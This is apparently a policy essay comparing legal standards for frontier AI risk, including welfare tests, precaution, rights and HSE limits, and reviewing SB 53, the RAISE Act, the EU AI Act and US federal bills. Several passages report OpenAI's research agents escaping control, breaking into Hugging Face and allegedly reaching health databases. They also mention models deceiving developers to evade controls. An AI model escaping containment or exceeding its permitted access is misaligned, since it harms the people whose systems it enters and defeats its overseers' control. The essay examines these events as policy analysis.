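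Francis reports Frick's reply that fairness to each individual is only one part of morality, and that people's wellbeing gives separate reasons that can outweigh it. Francis finds this needlessly complicated, because wellbeing would have to supply the whole justification. Both views require counting the possible deaths, and a right that each person holds separately does not reflect their number.

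### Traps

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong people even if it never harms them, because it reduces their autonomy. He compares it to a trap, which takes away people's option of walking safely across the ground even if nobody steps in it. Voice cloning takes away an option in the same way. A grandmother who gets a call from her grandson asking for money can no longer safely act on it, even if no fraudster ever calls her.

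Simons (2018), in a review for Jotwell, tests the idea that imposing a risk wrongs people by making some of their choices less safe. In the example, a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes no choice less safe than another. The surgeon has still plainly wronged the patient. Another Jotwell review raises the question of how an unnoticed game of Russian roulette could reduce the victim's autonomy once the gun has clicked and the danger has passed. An AI catastrophe that nobody could avoid is more like the sponge than like a trap that makes only one path unsafe. The simpler explanation is that these risks are wrong mainly because of the harm they might do.

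Oberdiek also argues that people who never fly, like the farmer Jeb, impose risks of their own and benefit from a general permission to do things that are about as risky. Simons suspects that this argument still relies indirectly on adding up. The argument is fair for aeroplanes, since farmers also put others at risk, for example by keeping a horse that might kick a visitor. But hardly anyone outside a few AI companies and laboratories does anything that might kill 100 million people, so those companies cannot say that everyone else benefits from the same permission.

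### Skiers and power stations

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out what risks people actually accept by comparing the death rates of various activities with their monetary benefits. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error. He found that, for the same benefit, people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as electric power.

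Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that his results depended heavily on his assumptions. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed people in 1978, many said that current risks were too high, so living with a risk does not show that people accept it. Respondents tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but they also cared about whether a danger was familiar and controllable. Later surveys suggested that people dislike imposed risks partly because such risks often have the potential to kill many people at once.

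The distinction between chosen and imposed risks is still useful for AI, though it does not always separate users from non-users. A subscriber chooses the risk of a bad answer from a chatbot, but faces the risk of a catastrophe with or without a subscription.

### Fifty deaths

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, set numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers an industry-imposed risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for a member of the public. The limit for workers, who have more choice and are paid, is 1 in 1,000, so HSE's allowance for consent is a factor of ten, compared with Starr's 1,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. If the risk to the public is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a company must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly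 more than they are worth.

The upper limit works like a right, because no amount of profit lets a chemical plant exceed it. The rule for the middle range is a cost-benefit test tilted towards safety. Together they avoid Nozick's problem by setting a line, although where to set it is a matter of judgement.

But these limits suit a plant that endangers the few thousand people who live nearby. A risk of 1 in a million to everyone in the world would mean 8,000 deaths a year on average. The AI model in the catastrophe example exposes each person to a risk of only 1 in 8 million, so it would count as broadly acceptable. HSE also has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Even that would not stop the model:

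| Yearly chance of 100 million deaths | Risk to each person | Average deaths a year | HSE's individual limits | HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 800 million | 10 | Broadly acceptable | Passes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | Broadly acceptable | Passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | Tolerable if the company reduces it as far as is reasonable | Fails |

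HSE wrote the 50-death limit for single industrial sites, which could not kill 100 million people. A limit for AI would have to get stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. The simplest way is to hold the average number of deaths constant. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of 50 deaths averages one death every 100 years. For 100 million deaths, the same average allows a chance of 1 in 10 billion a year. That is probably too strict, because it would forbid a lot of useful research on viruses, and because a model with a billion users does more good than one chemical plant.

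Lawmakers could choose a limit in between, such as capping the yearly chance of 100 million deaths at 1 in a million. The developer in the example would then have to make its model ten times safer, so the $100 million safeguard, which only halves the risk, would not be enough. Under a cost-benefit test, the developer could release the model with that safeguard, for a net gain of $94.9 billion a year. That gain would be lost if the developer could not meet the cap.

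The cap would also be very hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably estimate such a small chance of an AI catastrophe. A regulator might do better to turn the cap into rules about conduct, such as how a company must contain its agents, and use the number to guide how strict those rules should be.

### Pictures nobody agreed to

Rights are easier to apply when the harm has an identifiable victim. On December 2, 2026, the European Union began banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

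The people in the pictures are usually not the app's customers. The customers get what they want, so a consumer-welfare test would count the ban as a loss of output. A total-welfare test would probably support the ban, but only after weighing the customers' enjoyment against the victims' distress. The ban does not depend on that calculation. It is the clearest example in AI law of a limit that applies however much other people gain, so a more popular app would not have a better case.

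Most of the AI Act's protection for fundamental rights is less absolute than a ban. Public bodies and some companies must assess who is likely to be affected, and how, before they use certain high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. The assessment makes them consider people who never chose the system, but it does not by itself stop them from using the system. The amendment that introduced the nudification ban also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

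European human rights law can also require governments to protect people from dangerous activities. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. By the same reasoning, a government that ignored clear warnings about an AI system might violate the rights of people whom the system later killed.

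The European Court of Human Rights has been less willing to hear individuals complain about a danger that everyone shares. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), it ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, but rejected the claims of four elderly women because they had not shown that it affected them severely enough. Only their association could sue. Someone who complained about a 1 in 8 million risk from AI would probably face the same obstacle.

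The Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation to which the court belongs, has also written a treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Countries that join must manage AI's risks to human rights, offer remedies to people whose rights it violates, and consider the views of those it may affect. But the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and by late 2025 too few had done so.

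The treaty applies fully to governments and to companies that act for them, but each country may decide how to deal with other companies. It leaves out national security altogether, and it exempts research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That exemption might not apply to OpenAI's July 2026 tests, since its agents allegedly reached databases of health information.

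### The power to harm

American consumer law has no similar list of rights, but some scholars think it already protects people from being at a company's mercy. Herrine (2025), in *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, describes how federal agencies changed their use of the ban on unfair practices. For about four decades they had mostly tried to help consumers make informed choices. After the 2007 financial crisis, and especially under President Biden, they began to set minimum standards and stop companies from exploiting people who had little choice. Herrine calls this an "antidomination" approach and defends it.

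Political philosophers usually define domination as being subject to someone else's unchecked power, whether or not they use it. This explains why playing Russian roulette with someone wrongs them even if the chamber is empty. A company that could release dangerous agents whenever it liked would dominate the people they might attack, even if it meant well and no attack ever happened. Those people need a check on the company, such as an inspector who can stop a test, and it is possible to see that this check is missing without calculating the exact probability of harm.

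Herrine is mainly concerned with sellers' power over consumers. The agencies stretched the law to protect gig workers and small-business borrowers, who aren't ordinary consumers but still buy services from the company they deal with. Strangers have no dealings with the company and even less power over it than customers, who can at least cancel. The courts' broad reading of "consumer" would give the FTC some room to protect strangers.

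The unfairness test would still not give strangers a full right, because a large enough benefit can excuse an injury, and only Congress could change that. An antidomination reading of the test could influence which injuries the agency takes seriously and how carefully it checks a company's claims about benefits.

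## What would each standard mean for the oversight of frontier models?

Suppose an official has to decide what to do about a frontier model that a developer wants to release. The model would be worth $10 billion a year to its users and would earn the developer $2 billion. Criminals would use it in attacks that cost outsiders $4 billion a year. It would also have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, an expected loss of $10 billion, as in the earlier catastrophe example. The developer could add safeguards that slow the model down and make it refuse some harmless requests. They would cost users $3 billion a year and cut both kinds of harm by 80%.

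### One release, four answers

Under the consumer-welfare standard, the official prefers release without safeguards because it gives users $10 billion in benefits rather than $7 billion. A catastrophe would harm users too, but counting their share of the losses does not change the answer. If there are a billion users, their share is $1.25 billion without safeguards and $0.25 billion with safeguards, so they are still $2 billion better off without safeguards.

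Under a total-welfare test, releasing the model without safeguards is worse than keeping it off the market, because it produces $12 billion in gains and $14 billion in harm. With safeguards, the gains fall to $9 billion and the harm to $2.8 billion, for a net benefit of $6.2 billion.

A precautionary standard might rule out both versions. If the law required the annual chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in a million, these safeguards would not be enough, because they only reduce it to 1 in 500,000. The developer would have to keep working until it had cut the risk by 90%.

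A rights-based standard is harder to apply, because the result depends on whether we compare people's actual losses or their prospects in advance. Someone who loses their savings in an attack has a much stronger complaint than a user who loses $3 a year to safeguards, so comparing actual losses favours the safeguards. Comparing prospects favours the users, since each would lose about $2, after allowing for their own extra protection, while each outsider would gain about $1.50. Only a separate limit on mass death could rule out releasing the model with safeguards, because each person's risk of dying is well below the limits that British regulators use.

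| Standard | Decision | What the official needs to know | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | Release without safeguards ($10 billion against $7 billion) | What the model is worth to users | Whoever objects to the release |
| Total welfare | Release with safeguards (a gain of $6.2 billion against a loss of $2 billion) | Gains and harm to everyone, including a rough chance of catastrophe | Usually the agency that wants the safeguards |
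| Precaution, with a limit of 1 in a million | Neither version yet | Whether the chance of catastrophe is below the limit | The developer |
| Rights, judged by the actual victims | Release with safeguards, or neither version if mass death has its own limit | Who is at risk, how much, and whether victims would get compensation | The developer, once someone shows a serious risk |

The burden of proof matters a great deal because the evidence is poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a blueprint for federal rules because its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". If nobody can show whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, a developer cannot release the model if it has to prove safety, but can if an agency has to prove danger to stop it.

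The decision to require safeguards is easier because they prevent $3.2 billion in losses from attacks and cost $3 billion. They are therefore worth requiring even if the official thinks a catastrophe is impossible. With the safeguards in place, the model is worth releasing unless the chance of catastrophe without them exceeds about 1 in 24,000, roughly four times the estimate in the example.

### Publish, follow and report

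California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies whether or not the victims are customers, but the incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

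The catastrophe in the example would count if a 1 in 100,000 chance is "material", a term the law does not define. In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. By that test, a small chance of 100 million deaths would almost certainly be material. Most of the $4 billion of attacks would not count, because thousands of separate frauds are not a single incident and a criminal who uses a model to commit them is providing a form of human oversight.

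The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new model. But the law sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives no official the power to stop a release, so the developer in the example could release its model without safeguards if its own framework allowed it. In the law's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company that earns $2 billion a year from the model.

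Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late changes to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control therefore counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so their escape probably would not have counted under that category. But another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

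New York nearly went further. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That standard resembles negligence law, and a court would probably have weighed the model's benefits against its dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, aligned the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They removed the ban. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

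The final Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and New York's financial regulator can write new rules as the technology changes.

### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Systemic risks include serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, so the $4 billion of attacks in the example could count.

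Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

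A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include some of the damage to shared information that other laws miss. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

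The Code expressly recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. It also requires the developer to explain, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why its model is safe enough. But the developer chooses the level of acceptable risk and does not need approval before release. In the example, a company that set its limit at 1 in 200,000 could release the model with safeguards, but one that set it at 1 in a million could not.

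The Act also focuses on models that reach the European market and largely exempts research and testing before then, so it may not have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face. California's law does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that four measures recur in American state bills and international rules: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. With these measures, governments know much more about the risks than they used to, but the measures don't establish who should decide whether a risk is too high.

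### A benefit test in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill before the US Congress, addresses this question. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

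The bill uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers, so it covers some attacks by human criminals that California's law misses. It applies to internal use as well as releases. A company would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

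The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to assess them at least every six months. The evaluator would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

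This is close to a total-welfare test, but it differs in two important ways. In the example, the model without safeguards would pass because its $12 billion of benefits exceed its $10 billion of catastrophic risk. The $4 billion of harm from ordinary attacks makes the release a bad idea overall, but most of it falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The second difference is that the test only compares benefits with risk, whereas a good regulator would also consider whether another safeguard would be worth its cost.

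The definition also differs from a rights-based standard because it sets no upper limit on risk. If a developer could show that its model was likely to cure several major diseases, the benefits might outweigh a substantial chance of mass death. The evaluator would have to forecast those benefits, and the developer would have an incentive to supply optimistic figures.

It is also unclear what would happen to a company that failed the test. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that refuse an assessment or misreport their response to one, but its list of violations does not clearly include failing to reach an acceptable level of risk. The company would have to publish an edited version of the evaluator's report, which might embarrass it into acting, and the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for its safety framework. If the danger were imminent, the evaluator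 would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Stop the model or go to court?

The Secretary could then order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. At a hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A court could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, which is more than the developer in the example earns from its model.

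The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition might include any serious risk that already exists, even if the catastrophe is probably decades away. A court might well require a more urgent risk.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would make it much harder to stop a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

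Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider how leaving the model alone might harm the public.

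Calvin's objection is a good one. Suppose an official considers a 45-day halt to the example's model without safeguards. The halt would cost users and the developer about $1.5 billion and prevent attacks that would cost outsiders about $0.5 billion, so the net cost would be about $1 billion. If lives are valued at $10 million each, that is worth paying to remove even a 1 in a million chance of 100 million deaths. But if the halt would only save 50 people, the net cost would be twice the value of their lives, and the halt would fail a total-welfare test even if they were certain to die without it. It would probably pass a rights-based test. A court that heard only about the cost of the halt could not tell these cases apart.

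Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and he compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, also describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". An official who could stop a model without good evidence might use that power to punish a company for its politics.

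Mowshowitz replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He adds that the government has already done this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. A formal power with a quick appeal would be an improvement. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come close to this, but a company generally could not challenge one in court until the Secretary had issued a final order. An earlier court hearing would protect companies better without making the government wait to act.

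The Anthropic draft is weaker in only some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But its evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, which would give the evaluators a reason to be lenient. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the draft's language on state laws and was open to changing other parts.

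### A floor or a ceiling?

Both federal proposals would override some state laws. President Trump had already told agencies, in an executive order on December 11, 2025, to challenge state laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress can override state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

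In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 was already in force when the bill was introduced, so lawyers could argue about whether its obligations count as "new". But a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

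States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, such as negligence law, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Anthropic draft goes further and would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It might block the order that Public Citizen is seeking against the AI companies.

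Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The concern is reasonable because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. But it is weaker for frontier safety than for other parts of AI law, because New York has already rewritten its Act to match California's. Critics worry more about the future. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the June draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

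The economics of externalities supports a national rule but not necessarily a ceiling. A state that allows the release of a dangerous model endangers people in other states, so some states will regulate too little. A state that regulates too strictly can also deprive users elsewhere of a good product. A federal minimum would deal with the first problem, and a uniform federal rule would deal with both if Congress chose the right one. But Congress might choose the wrong rule, or leave a good one unchanged for a decade while the technology changes. Overriding state laws is therefore much easier to justify if a federal agency can tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department update its requirements for safety frameworks every year, while Hashim reports that the Anthropic draft would leave any stronger rules to Congress.

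### Do strict rules protect the biggest companies?

Andrew Ferguson's warning about a regulatory moat applies to these laws as well as to an antitrust exemption. If complying with a safety law costs $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of that revenue on compliance, while a rival with $500 million spends 10%. The rival might raise its prices, sell itself to a larger company or leave the market.

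Privacy law offers some evidence for this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after Europe's data protection rules took effect in 2018. The market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to smaller vendors. The number of vendors later recovered. But those rules also applied to small companies, while most of the new AI laws try to spare them.

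The FRONTIER Act has three levels of requirements. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it. Companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also need a safety framework and annual audits. Only companies with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over that period would have to hire a licensed evaluator. This would put the heaviest burden on a handful of very large companies, which makes it hard to see the bill mainly as a way to protect them from start-ups. But a company approaching the top level might prefer to stay just below it.

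A total-welfare test should also count the harm from less competition. In the example, release with safeguards is $8.2 billion a year better than release without them. If the rule also let the developer raise its price, that would mostly move money from users to the developer. Release without safeguards would be the better choice only if the rule destroyed more than $8.2 billion of value by pricing out users or slowing innovation. That is possible over many years, but it would be a large loss for one rule to cause.

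The Cato Institute fears that high compliance costs and aggressive evaluators under the June draft would make developers refuse to produce lawful speech that looks risky. Large companies could afford to argue with an evaluator, but smaller ones might find it cheaper to give in.

Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, because their models can harm people who don't use them too. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the American threshold in just over a year. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its June framework that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.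 The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's computing and revenue thresholds, but not lower them.
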